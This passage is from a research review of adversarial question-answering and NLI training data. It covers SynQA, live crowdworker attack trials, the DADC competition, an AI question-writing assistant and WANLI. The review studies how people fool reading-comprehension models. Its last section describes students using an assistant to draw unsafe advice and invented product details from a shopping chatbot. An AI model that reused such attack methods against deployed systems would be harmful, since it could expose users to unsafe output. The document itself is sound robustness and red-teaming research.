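| Training data | BiDAF part | BERT part | RoBERTa part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 |
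| SynQA | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 |
| SynQA-Ext | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 |
| One non-expert person | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Taking the better synthetic model on each part, synthetic data improved on human data alone by 2.3, 4.1 and 4.9 points. The gains for SynQA were 2.1, 3.5 and 4.9 points. All of these gains are larger than the usual variation between seeds, which was 0.5 to 1.8 points. On the RoBERTa part, the gain closed about a quarter of the gap between the model trained on human data and a non-expert. By comparison, the last 2,000 human adversarial questions had added only 0.5 F1 overall.

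The researchers also trained ELECTRA on the same questions to see whether the synthetic data helped a different model. Its scores rose from 76.5 to 76.9 on the BiDAF part, from 68.1 to 70.3 on the BERT part and from 58.0 to 61.0 on the RoBERTa part. Nobody had written AdversarialQA to fool ELECTRA, so these gains can't come from correcting the errors of the models in the loop. However, the gains are smaller than RoBERTa's and come from a single run. ELECTRA without synthetic data also did about as well as RoBERTa with it, so switching to a better pre-trained model was about as useful as generating hundreds of thousands of questions.

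Two features of the experiment make it hard to say why the synthetic data helped. First, the test questions came from the same collection process as the questions used to train BART. Second, none of the final models in the 2021 study was trained first on ordinary synthetic questions, which had already helped BERT in Alberti and colleagues' experiments. Some of SynQA's gain may therefore have come from additional training rather than from harder questions.

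### Transfer to other datasets

If the synthetic questions had only taught RoBERTa to imitate AdversarialQA, they should have done little for other kinds of questions. The researchers therefore tested the models on the MRQA collection, the same 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used. Synthetic data improved the score on nine of them. These are the F1 scores on half of the collection:

| Dataset | SQuAD and AdversarialQA | SynQA | SynQA-Ext |
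|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 90.2 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| NewsQA | 58.0 | 60.0 | 63.1 |
| TriviaQA | 70.8 | 70.2 | 65.5 |
| SearchQA | 25.5 | 29.5 | 34.3 |
| HotpotQA | 72.0 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| NaturalQuestions | 68.7 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| Average | 64.2 | 66.3 | 66.9 |

The largest gain was 8.8 points on SearchQA, which pairs trivia questions with snippets from a search engine. The researchers say that synthetic data caused no significant losses on the datasets where it didn't help. That is true of SynQA, but SynQA-Ext lost 5.3 points on TriviaQA.

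These gains are compatible with the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found on the same datasets, because the training data differed. The SynQA models were also trained on SQuAD's standard questions, which alone might prevent most of the losses. SynQA's synthetic questions covered far more passages than AdversarialQA does, and they were not limited to questions that had fooled a model.

### Skills gained and lost

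An average score over a whole dataset can hide the loss of a particular skill. CheckList is a method for testing skills one at a time, mostly with short passages made from templates. In one item, the passage describes Lauren as a Japanese adviser, and the question is what Lauren's job is. The correct answer is "adviser", and a model fails if it returns "a Japanese adviser".

Across 24 tests, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD had an average failure rate of 34.3%. Adding the human-written adversarial questions in AdversarialQA lowered it to 22.4%, and adding synthetic data as well lowered it to 20.7% with SynQA and 19.3% with SynQA-Ext. The human-written questions therefore reduced failures much more than the synthetic ones did. On questions containing "not", for example, they cut the failure rate from 85.9% to 0.3%.

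The small further drop in the average conceals large changes in both directions:

| Skill | SQuAD and AdversarialQA | SynQA | SynQA-Ext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a profession from a nationality | 37.5% | 23.7% | 5.9% |
| Working out whom "his" or "her" refers to | 33.4% | 23.2% | 8.7% |
| Recognising a change of profession | 14.8% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Ignoring a random added sentence | 14.5% | 6.3% | 8.4% |
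| Telling who did something from whom it was done to | 29.9% | 42.0% | 18.3% |
| Working out whom "he" or "she" refers to | 0.4% | 4.7% | 15.5% |
| Comparing two people using opposites | 72.8% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| Understanding "the former" and "the latter" | 94.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

SynQA-Ext did better than the model without synthetic data on 15 of the tests and worse on 7. Two skills, telling professions from nationalities and understanding "his" and "her", account for about three quarters of its net improvement.

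Some of the tasks that models got worse at after synthetic training are trivial for people. In one passage about Gabriel and Rebecca, she is an author and he is an executive. When asked who the executive was, a model answered "Rebecca". RoBERTa failed 0.4% of such items before synthetic training, while SynQA-Ext, which had been trained on synthetic data, failed 15.5%.

This result varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 8.4 points), so some copies of SynQA-Ext probably handled these pronouns well and others badly. The researchers warn about this variation in general. Developers should therefore check the copy they plan to use rather than assume that a particular skill will always get worse. A developer who looked only at F1 on AdversarialQA would have missed the problem, because SynQA-Ext improved on all three parts.

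### What another 1.5 million questions added

SynQA-Ext trained on almost six times as many synthetic questions as SynQA, yet its AdversarialQA scores were nearly the same. Its F1 differed from SynQA's by +0.2, +0.6 and −0.2 on the three test parts. On the validation questions, SynQA-Ext scored 0.3 to 0.9 points lower on every part.

The extra questions changed results more outside AdversarialQA. Compared with SynQA, SynQA-Ext gained 3.1 points on NewsQA and 4.8 on SearchQA, but lost 4.7 on TriviaQA. Its average CheckList failure rate was 1.4 points lower, but live attackers fooled it more often than they fooled SynQA.

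A likely explanation is that the new passages added topics and vocabulary but no new kinds of difficulty, since the same BART model wrote all of the questions using patterns learned from the same human examples. The new topics and vocabulary could help on a dataset with unfamiliar subject matter without making the question-answering model better at the reasoning that AdversarialQA requires. To get more from additional questions, a developer would probably have to change the generator or give it new human examples.

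### Newer data and the human share

Newer pipelines can work without people writing or checking the examples. In *VAULT* (2025), Llama 4 Scout writes adversarial statements for natural language inference, three language models check them, and a small RoBERTa trains on the results. *VAULT* reports a best accuracy of 80.27% on Adversarial NLI. That is hard to reconcile with Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, in which a larger RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI itself scored only 56.1%. The difference may come from how the examples were selected or scored, so we can't safely conclude that machine-written data beat human data here.

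In the 2021 question-answering study, SynQA, which trained on both human and synthetic questions, scored about 6, 10 and 12 points higher on the three parts of AdversarialQA than the RoBERTa model trained only on cleaned synthetic questions. Human questions made up 27% of SynQA's training questions, and human adversarial questions only 7%. The human adversarial questions probably produced most of the gain, because training on SQuAD questions alone helps RoBERTa little on the harder parts.

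It is less clear how small the human share could be. RoBERTa's scores levelled off early, which suggests that a developer could manage with far fewer than 30,000 human adversarial questions, but the researchers measured those scores without synthetic data. A smaller human set would also give the generator fewer examples to learn from, so the synthetic questions might get worse.

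## Testing synthetic training against new human attackers

SynQA and SynQA-Ext did well on AdversarialQA, but people had written those questions earlier to fool other models. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* also reports a live trial in which crowdworkers wrote new questions to fool four trained models. They fooled SynQA about half as often as they fooled a model trained on the same human data without synthetic questions. The difference is probably real, but we can't tell from the trial whether it came from the adversarial content of the synthetic questions.

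### A randomised trial of four models

The four models were RoBERTa trained on SQuAD only, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, and two models, SynQA and SynQA-Ext, that were also trained on synthetic questions.

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After a short introduction to the interface, each worker wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and saw how the model answered. The passages came from the test split, so the models had not trained on them.

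A program assigned each worker to a model by hashing the worker's ID, which means turning it into an effectively random number that is always the same for that ID. Workers who came back for more tasks therefore faced the same model again. Workers did not know which model they had.

Annotators earned $0.20 per question plus $0.50 for each validated win, regardless of which of the four models they were attacking. No annotator could write more than 50 questions, so a few very productive people couldn't dominate the results. For each model, 30 to 40 annotators wrote a total of 705 to 820 questions.

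An expert checked every question that a model appeared to get wrong, and only confirmed errors counted. The researchers did not check the rest, because they had examined 50 questions that a model answered correctly and found them all valid.

Workers were randomly assigned to models and the pay rates were equal, but workers earned bonuses less often against the better models. At the error rates the researchers found, an average worker could expect about 8.8 cents in bonuses per question against the model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, and about 4.4 cents against SynQA. Some workers may have noticed that their attacks rarely earned a bonus and settled for easy questions, which would make SynQA look somewhat harder to fool than it is.

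### Averaging over questions or over annotators

Dynabench's validated model error rate (vMER) pools all the questions written against a model. If annotator *i* wrote *n<sub>i</sub>* questions, of which *e<sub>i</sub>* produced a confirmed error, and there were *A* annotators, then

$$\text{vMER} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{A} e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{A} n_i}$$

Someone who writes 50 questions has ten times as much influence on this rate as someone who writes five. To give everyone equal influence, the researchers proposed the macro-averaged version, mvMER, which first works out each annotator's own rate and then averages those rates:

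$$\text{mvMER} = \frac{1}{A} \sum_{i=1}^{A} \frac{e_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose that Ana writes 50 questions and fools the model twice, while Ben writes five and also fools it twice:

| | Questions | Confirmed errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| vMER | 55 | 4 | 7.3% |
| mvMER | – | – | 22% |

The vMER of 7.3% is the chance that a randomly chosen question fooled the model. The mvMER of 22% is the average of the annotators' individual success rates. Neither is more correct in general. vMER is better for budgeting, while mvMER depends less on who wrote the most questions. But mvMER gives a lot of weight to annotators like Ben, whose rate would have been 20% or 60% if one question had gone differently.

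These were the results:

| Model | mvMER | vMER |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 20.7% | 21.4% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| SynQA | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| SynQA-Ext | 12.3% | 9.2% |

Both measures rank the models in the same order. Adding synthetic data to the human data cut the error rate by 8.8 points on both measures, a relative reduction of 50% in mvMER and 57% in vMER. Adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD had cut it by 3.1 or 5.9 points, depending on the measure.

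For every model except the one trained only on SQuAD, vMER is lower than mvMER, which means the people who wrote more questions tended to have lower success rates. They may have been working quickly for the base pay, or the most successful attackers may have stopped early.

### How certain the difference is

The published rates are enough for a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Take 750 questions and 35 annotators per model as round figures, and suppose at first that every question is independent of the others. The standard error of the difference between two rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each based on *n* questions, is

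$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With vMERs of 15.5% and 6.7%, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the difference is 8.8 points, plus or minus about 3.

This is too optimistic because the questions are not independent. Some people are better at fooling models than others, and one person may reuse the same trick. Twenty questions from one writer therefore contain less information than 20 questions from 20 writers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language model evaluation, recommends adjusting standard errors when test questions come in related groups.

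Medical and educational trials have the same problem when they randomise whole clinics or classes. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, as the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. Here each annotator is a group. If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who wrote a question. If ρ is 1, each annotator either always succeeds or always fails. With *m* questions per annotator, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

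$$DE = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor, so even a small correlation matters if each person contributes a lot of data. With 100 observations per person and ρ at 0.01, the standard error is 1.41 times as large. This is another reason to limit how many questions each worker can write.

Annotators in the trial wrote an average of about 21 questions each. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 2, and the margin around the 8.8-point difference grows from about 3 points to 4.5. The next table gives the margins, in percentage points, for four comparisons of vMER. The correlations are assumed, not estimated from the trial.

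| Comparison | Difference | Margin if ρ = 0 | Margin if ρ = 0.05 | Margin if ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only v. SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 5.9 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA v. SynQA | 8.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA v. SynQA-Ext | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| SynQA v. SynQA-Ext | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 |

SynQA's advantage over the model without synthetic data holds up well, since the correlation would have to be about 0.34 before the interval reached zero. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations are between 0 and 0.20, although that figure comes from a different field and the range is wide.

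The annotators wrote unequal numbers of questions, which increases the uncertainty further. A very cautious estimate replaces the average group size with the largest possible, 50 questions. The margin is then 5.8 points with ρ at 0.05 and 7.6 with ρ at 0.10, both still below 8.8. With ρ at 0.20 it would be 10.3, but the true margin would be smaller because the annotators averaged 21 questions and so could not all have written 50.

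The mvMER needs a separate calculation because it averages about 35 individual rates, and its precision depends on how much those rates vary. If their standard deviation were 15 points within each group, the margin of error around the 8.8-point difference would be about 7 points. The standard deviation would have to reach about 19 points before the interval included zero. This evidence is weaker than the vMER result, but it still favours SynQA.

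SynQA's 2.5-point lead over SynQA-Ext is slightly smaller than the margin of error, even assuming no clustering. The lead might be real, but the trial is weak evidence that the extra 1.5 million synthetic questions made the model easier to fool.

The live trial also gives only modest support for the benefit of human adversarial data on its own, although AdversarialQA has a large effect on fixed adversarial tests. The first two models differ by 5.9 points in vMER, which is within the margin of error when ρ is 0.10, and by only 3.1 points in mvMER.

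People attacked only one trained copy of each model in the trial, so none of these margins include the variation between random seeds.

### Explaining a halved error rate

The researchers conclude that SynQA is considerably harder for people to fool. They also suggest that fixed adversarial tests may understate how much a model has improved in live use, because SynQA gained only a few F1 points on those tests while its error rate against people fell by half.

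The first conclusion is well supported because the trial was randomised, both models trained with synthetic data did better than the model trained without it, and the two ways of averaging gave consistent results.

The second is harder to judge because the two tests contain different mixtures of questions. AdversarialQA contains only questions that had already fooled a model, whereas the live trial counted every question, and even the model trained only on SQuAD answered almost four in five of them correctly. On the RoBERTa part of AdversarialQA, synthetic data closed about a tenth of the gap to a perfect F1. On ordinary SQuAD questions, it raised F1 from 90.2 to 94.3, closing about 42% of the gap, which is much closer to the fall in the live error rate.

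F1 and error rates are different measures, so this comparison is only suggestive, but SynQA may have done well against live attackers partly because it was better at questions of ordinary difficulty. Crowdworkers who earn base pay for any question will write many of these. If so, the halved error rate would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of robustness to the hardest attacks.

### The missing comparison groups

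SynQA was trained on many more questions, and for longer, than the model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Its additional questions came from a generator that had learned from adversarial examples. Any of these differences could have made SynQA harder to fool, and the trial had no comparison groups to separate their effects.

The most important missing comparison is with a model trained first on synthetic questions from a generator trained only on SQuAD. If people had fooled this model as rarely as they fooled SynQA, the adversarial content would have added nothing. The fixed tests give some reason to expect that they would have fooled it more often. When RoBERTa was trained on synthetic questions alone, those from a generator trained on adversarial data helped much more with hard questions than those from the SQuAD-only generator, but nobody in the trial attacked these models.

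*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on this point, from a different task. It trained generators to imitate a limited set of human attacks, then tested models trained with these imitations on attacks from later rounds of collection, using Adversarial NLI and a hate speech dataset. Adding the imitations to the human attacks in training raised accuracy on two unseen rounds of Adversarial NLI from 32.5% to 43.4% and from 29.4% to 40.2%. Guessing gives about 33%, so the models went from no better than guessing to somewhat better.

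Methods that did not learn from human attackers made the models less robust. This supports the idea that synthetic data has to imitate human attacks to help against people. But the people who wrote the later rounds were attacking other models, so the test used a fixed set of attacks. The result also may not apply to question answering.

The trial also lacked a group with as much extra human adversarial data as SynQA had synthetic data, so it can't show whether a synthetic question is as useful for training as a human one. At AdversarialQA's average price, 314,811 more human questions would have cost about $236,000, so the researchers understandably didn't collect them. A smaller comparison, with 10,000 additional questions of each kind, would have cost about $7,500.

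The trial also didn't test a model trained only on synthetic data, so its results support adding synthetic data to human data but provide little evidence about leaving out the human data.

The conclusion is also limited because the human attackers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages from the same source as the training passages. Questions about news reports, contracts or medical leaflets might expose weaknesses that synthetic questions about Wikipedia don't address.

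### Attackers who had studied the model

An average of 21 questions gives a person little time to learn how a model fails. Attackers had much more time in the competition that Romero Diaz and colleagues entered at the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection. Under the rules in the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), teams could question the model from test accounts as often as they liked. Each team then had to submit 100 questions on new passages for the same model. An expert validated the submissions, and the team with the highest vMER won.

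The model was probably the ELECTRA version from the 2021 study, which the researchers released publicly. Its Hugging Face page describes the same two stages as SynQA's training, with about one pass through the synthetic questions and then two through SQuAD and AdversarialQA. The page also directs readers to Dynabench to try the model.

Romero Diaz and colleagues' three linguists fooled the model with 45 of their 100 questions by their own count. The winning team's paper, *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022), reports an error rate of 62%, although the organisers had not yet validated it. The team came from several departments at the University of Texas at Austin, including linguistics and computer science.

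The team started with a list of things that might be hard for a model, from negation to reasoning about what a person believes. They tried each on a small sample of questions, measured how often it fooled the model, and noted how many passages it suited. The model handled most of them surprisingly well, and only a few consistently fooled it more than half the time.

The team also asked questions with no sensible answer to see what the model would answer by default. Given a passage about Stephen Austin, who colonised Texas, and a question about a Golden Globe award for best actor in 1997, the model answered "Stephen Austin". It couldn't decline the question because it always had to return a span. It tended to return one of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question, that was prominent in the passage or close to words from the question. The team then picked passages with several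 people, places or dates and wrote questions whose correct answer was one of the less prominent ones.

These are some of the questions that still fooled the model, despite its synthetic training:

| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which venue hosted the Opry on June 13, 1935? | Dixie Tabernacle | Hillsboro Theatre | See that the show moved to Hillsboro in October 1934 and left on June 13, 1936 |
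| The wizards who started Hogwarts were worried about whose death? | Godric Gryffindor | The founders | Work out that "their deaths" refers to the founders themselves |
| What feature would a Boeing "737-300C" have, going by the name of the 737-200C? | Automatic wheel brakes, cut short | Conversion between passenger and cargo use | Apply a naming rule to an aircraft that the passage doesn't mention |

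The Opry question shows that the old weakness of relying on matching words remained. The passage contains "June 13, 1936", and the model chose the venue next to that date. Another attack used a question that seems, until its last word, to ask about the person whom the singer Buddy Holly approached. It actually asks who called that person. The correct answer was Holly, but the model returned Dion, the man Holly called.

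At least one question was less fair than the one about the Opry. It asked for the nine composers whom Aaron Copland was excited to be close to in Paris. The team's answer spanned two sentences and included Webern, Berg and Bartók, but the passage says only that these three "also impressed him". The competition required every question to have a single valid answer, so a strict validator might have rejected this one. The final rate could therefore be lower than 62%.

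A rate of 45% or 62% against a strengthened ELECTRA is consistent with the 8.8% for SynQA and the 1.86% that crowdworkers later achieved against an ELECTRA model with similar training. The experts could practise first and skip unpromising passages. Kovatchev and colleagues were competing for the highest rate and spent five to ten minutes on each passage, with up to about ten people suggesting ideas. A low error rate in a crowdworker trial therefore measures how well a model resists quick attacks by people with little preparation, and a determined expert may still fool it more than half the time.

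The competition can't show whether synthetic data helped against experts, because both teams attacked the same model. A model without synthetic training might have failed on 80% of their questions, or also on 62%. Synthetic training might remove the common weaknesses that crowdworkers find quickly and leave the rarer ones that experts look for. The results fit this explanation but also fit several others.

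The competition's second track came closer to comparing training data fairly. Each team submitted 10,000 training examples from any source, human or generated. The organisers planned to train five ELECTRA models on each set, each with a different random seed. They would then score the models on the questions from the first track and take the median of the best three. This keeps the amount of data equal and reduces the influence of a lucky seed. The test questions were new and written by people, but they were written against a different model, so nobody adapted to the models in this track.

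No one appears to have repeated the four-model trial in question answering, so its result rests on one experiment with about 3,000 questions.

### An experiment that would settle more

A better trial would keep the random assignment and add the missing groups. Each model would train on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, except in the last group:

| Training data | What the group would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra, but as many training steps as the other groups | Whether longer training is enough |
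| 10,000 new human adversarial questions | The value of more human data |
| 10,000 synthetic adversarial questions | Whether a synthetic question is worth as much as a human one |
| 300,000 synthetic adversarial questions | The benefit of a much larger quantity |
| 300,000 ordinary synthetic questions | Whether adversarial content matters |
| 300,000 synthetic adversarial questions and no human ones | Whether synthetic data can replace human data in training |

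The same models should filter and relabel both kinds of synthetic question, so that only the questions differ. Each group would need several trained copies of the model, with annotators randomly assigned to them. The experts who validate the errors shouldn't know which model made them. Some annotators should get time to practise on their model before errors are counted, and some should work on passages from outside Wikipedia.

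The difference between adversarial and ordinary synthetic data may be smaller than the 8.8 points between SynQA and the model without synthetic data, so the trial would have to be larger. Suppose that the true error rates were 9% and 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.09 \cdot 0.91 + 0.12 \cdot 0.88)}{(0.12 - 0.09)^2} \approx 1{,}630$$

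independent questions. If each annotator writes 20 questions and ρ is 0.05, the design effect of 1.95 raises this to about 3,200 questions from 160 annotators. Six groups would need roughly 19,000 questions and 960 people.

At the 2021 trial's rates, those questions would cost about $5,000, including bonuses but not platform fees, practice time or validation. Even with much better pay, the total would be less than AdversarialQA cost to collect. Finding enough suitable workers might be harder than raising the money, since "Beat the AI" turned away nearly half of the people it screened.

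## People writing with a question generator

A generator can suggest questions much faster than a person can write them, but a person can notice when one doesn't fit its answer. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues combined the two in a generative annotation assistant, which suggests questions to a crowdworker who decides whether and how to use them. The assistant made it much quicker to collect questions that fool the model, but the suggestions that led to the most such questions did not produce the best training data.

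### How the assistant works

The assistant is a BART question generator built into a version of the Dynabench interface. The process for one question is:

1. The annotator reads a Wikipedia passage and highlights an answer. In some versions, the answer selector SAL suggests one.
2. The annotator can press a button to get a question for that answer from BART.
3. The annotator accepts the question, edits it or its answer, asks for another, or ignores the suggestion and writes a new question.
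4. In the adversarial versions, an ELECTRA model answers, and the annotator sees whether the question fooled it.
5. Three other workers check whether the question is valid.

One passage says that the ice hockey player Zdeno Chara set a record with a shot of 105.4 mph and has since broken that record three times. For the answer "105.4 mph", the assistant might suggest asking how fast Chara's record shot was. The annotator could keep the answer and ask instead which speed Chara went on to beat three times. (Both questions are invented.)

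BART generates a stock of questions in advance, so the interface needs a rule for which to show first. The researchers compared three:

- **Likelihood sampling** starts with the questions that BART considers most probable, which tend to be well formed and ordinary.
- **Adversarial sampling** starts with the questions for which ELECTRA's answer has the lowest F1 against the intended answer.
- **Uncertainty sampling** starts with the questions for which ELECTRA has the least confidence in the span it selects, whether or not that span is right.

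Adversarial and uncertainty sampling favour hard or faulty questions. The researchers hoped that even a faulty question would give the annotator a useful starting point.

### Twenty ways to collect questions

The experiment collected 2,000 validated questions in each of 20 settings. In two settings, people had no assistant and wrote either ordinary questions or questions meant to fool ELECTRA. In three more, they had an assistant but did not try to fool a model. In the other 15, they had an assistant and tried to fool ELECTRA. In nine of these, the assistant suggested only questions, using BART generators trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA or both, each with the three sampling rules. In the other six, it also suggested answers, and used only the generators trained on AdversarialQA or on both datasets.

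The researchers randomly assigned workers to settings and didn't tell them which generator or sampling rule they had. They trained a separate ELECTRA model on each set of 2,000 questions. The table compares unassisted attacks with the six settings that used the generator trained on AdversarialQA. The last three columns give the F1 of the ELECTRA models, and MRQA is the average over the 12 datasets used in earlier comparisons.

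| Suggestions | Seconds per question | Fooled the model | Seconds per validated success | BERT part | RoBERTa part | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Questions, likelihood | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 | 36.9 | 29.8 | 56.8 |
| Questions, adversarial | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 | 34.9 | 28.1 | 56.7 |
| Questions, uncertainty | 72.1 | 5.20% | 1,776 | 37.3 | 27.0 | 55.7 |
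| Questions and answers, likelihood | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 | 40.3 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Questions and answers, adversarial | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 55.2 |
| Questions and answers, uncertainty | 49.9 | 7.80% | 854 | 38.9 | 30.6 | 56.3 |

In the quickest setting, writers took 668 seconds (about 11 minutes) per validated success, compared with 81 minutes without help. Most of this improvement came from a success rate five times as high, though each question also took about 28% less time. At $15 an hour, each success would cost about $2.80 in writing time instead of about $20.

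Without answer suggestions, adversarial sampling slightly increased the time people took per question, from 61.5 to 63.9 seconds, and uncertainty sampling increased it more. Strange suggestions take time to understand and fix. With this generator, also suggesting the answer saved about 16 to 22 seconds per question and made the work more like checking than writing.

When people chose their own answers, they requested an average of 0.73 suggestions per question from the assistant, so they must have written at least a quarter of those questions without one. With answer suggestions, the average rose to 0.91. These figures count requests, not edits, so they don't show how much of the final wording came from BART.

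### More successes without a better model

Adversarial sampling with answer suggestions fooled ELECTRA most often, but training on data collected with likelihood sampling gave a higher score on the BERT part, 40.3 F1 against 36.2. A generator trained on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA reached a slightly higher fooling rate of 9.53%, but the model trained on the resulting questions scored only 35.5 F1.

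The contrast between fooling rate and training value is even clearer among people who weren't trying to fool a model. When they were given adversarial suggestions from a SQuAD-trained generator, 4.02% of their questions fooled ELECTRA, more than twice the rate for unassisted attackers. But a model trained on these questions scored 26.1 F1 on the BERT part, compared with 34.2 for one trained on unassisted attackers' questions and 28.3 for one trained on ordinary unassisted questions.

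One reason may be that successes were always a small part of the data, even at 9.46%. The questions that did not fool the model probably matter more for training. Another possible reason is that adversarial sampling selects questions whose labelled answers disagree with ELECTRA's, including those with wrong labels. Validation should remove most of the wrong labels, but the validators' agreement was only moderate (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If 2% of the questions were faulty and still passed, they could account for 40 of the roughly 189 successes.

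The 6.1-point gain from likelihood sampling on the BERT part is also the best result among 15 assisted settings, and the researchers don't report how much scores vary between random seeds. Averaging all six assisted settings in the table gives a more cautious estimate. Their average scores were 37.4 on the BERT part and 29.4 on the RoBERTa part, which are 3.2 and 2.5 points above unassisted attacks.

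These gains depended on adversarial questions that people had written earlier. When the generator was trained only on SQuAD, people using it still fooled ELECTRA more often than people without help, but the three models trained on the resulting questions scored between 27.7 and 31.1 on the BERT part, below the unassisted 34.2. The generator therefore makes new human questions cheaper by reusing old ones. A project that first had to collect AdversarialQA, at $27,000, would need about 1,500 model-fooling questions to recover that cost at the wage above. AdversarialQA is already public, so this cost matters mainly for tasks that have no such dataset yet.

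### Whether suggestions narrow what people write

Bartolo and colleagues argue that fully synthetic data has limited variety because a model produces every example without further human input. They add that synthetic questions may not stay useful against a different model or in a later round. They let people edit and reject suggestions to address both problems. The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it because none of the 20 settings used synthetic questions alone.

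Suggestions could also reduce variety by drawing people towards the kinds of question the generator tends to produce. All 15 assisted adversarial settings produced models that did worse than the model from the unassisted setting on both MRQA and the BiDAF part of AdversarialQA. When the generator was trained on AdversarialQA, scores on DROP rose from 43.4 F1 to between 44.8 and 49.5, but scores on SearchQA fell from 36.6 to between 23.5 and 33.2. This is consistent with the generator leading people towards the reasoning that AdversarialQA emphasises and away from other kinds of question.

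Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to every training set removed much of the performance loss on the BiDAF part, where 10 of the 15 assisted settings then beat the unassisted one. On MRQA, 13 of the 15 still did worse than it. The SQuAD questions therefore made up for some of what the assisted data lacked, but people writing alone seem to have contributed something else too.

Paying people for originality might make the questions they write with a generator more varied. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches, half of them with an AI assistant. Among people with the assistant, those paid for originality wrote more varied texts than those paid for quality, although the difference was statistically significant only for the pitches. Those paid for originality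 kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. Their texts were still less varied than those of people working alone. For adversarial questions, a comparable incentive would be a larger bonus for successful attacks that differ from earlier ones.

### Machines write and people revise

The earlier *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to write examples for natural language inference, and crowdworkers to revise and label them. Nobody tried to fool a live model. The process started with MultiNLI examples on which a RoBERTa model's predictions had kept changing during training. GPT-3 received each of these with four similar examples and wrote five new ones in the same pattern.

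One original example gave a 5% chance that a part has no defect, then restated this as a 95% chance that it has one. GPT-3's version first stated that 1% of the seats were vacant, then that 99% were occupied.

A filter kept the half of the new examples on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most. For an example *x*, the measure was

$$\sigma(x) = \max_{y} \, \text{SD}_e\big(p_e(y \mid x)\big)$$

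where *p<sub>e</sub>*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the copy of RoBERTa saved after training pass *e* gives to label *y*, and SD is the standard deviation across those copies. This measure doesn't need a correct label, so the program could apply it before any person had read the example.

Two crowdworkers then reviewed each example. The final dataset has 107,885 examples, of which only 3.54% contain a revision. This figure understates how often workers edited, because the researchers kept a revision only when both workers had made one. The researchers also discouraged heavy editing, because workers who rewrote freely in pilot studies reintroduced the same phrasing that had revealed the labels in earlier datasets.

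The workers therefore contributed mainly by judging the examples. GPT-3 had received equal numbers of patterns for each label, but people judged only 15% of the final examples to be contradictions. If the researchers had kept the intended labels, many would have been wrong.

RoBERTa's accuracy after training on different datasets was:

| Training data | HANS | Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 78.1% | 32.4% |
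| WANLI | 89.3% | 41.1% |
| Adversarial NLI | 80.6% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial NLI and WANLI | 88.6% | 56.6% |

Models trained on WANLI beat models trained on MultiNLI, which is almost four times as large, on all eight outside tests. The gain was 11 points on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, whereas Wallace and colleagues' 20 rounds of human attacks had made almost no difference there. But on tests made of human-written attacks, training on WANLI helped far less than training on other human-written attacks, and adding WANLI to those attacks gained only 1.4 points.

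WANLI also contains patterns that help a model guess the label. A model that saw only the second statement of each pair guessed correctly 41.6% of the time, compared with 49.6% for MultiNLI and 33% by chance. Words such as "second" and "was" were associated with particular labels for no obvious reason, and Liu and colleagues suspect these associations come from GPT-3.

### Help with attacking current models

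Studies of newer assistants also find more successful attacks. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students tried to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe advice or invented product details. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 with an AI assistant, in varying order. The assistant suggested three messages at a time and explained what each was meant to expose. The average success rate was 4.0% alone and 14.2% with the assistant, although 35 students succeeded in neither condition.

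With help, each student tried an average of 3.3 types of attack instead of 2.5. The group as a whole tried no new types, because it had already covered them all without help. Six students said they were drawn towards the assistant's style, and one began writing similar messages after using a few suggestions.

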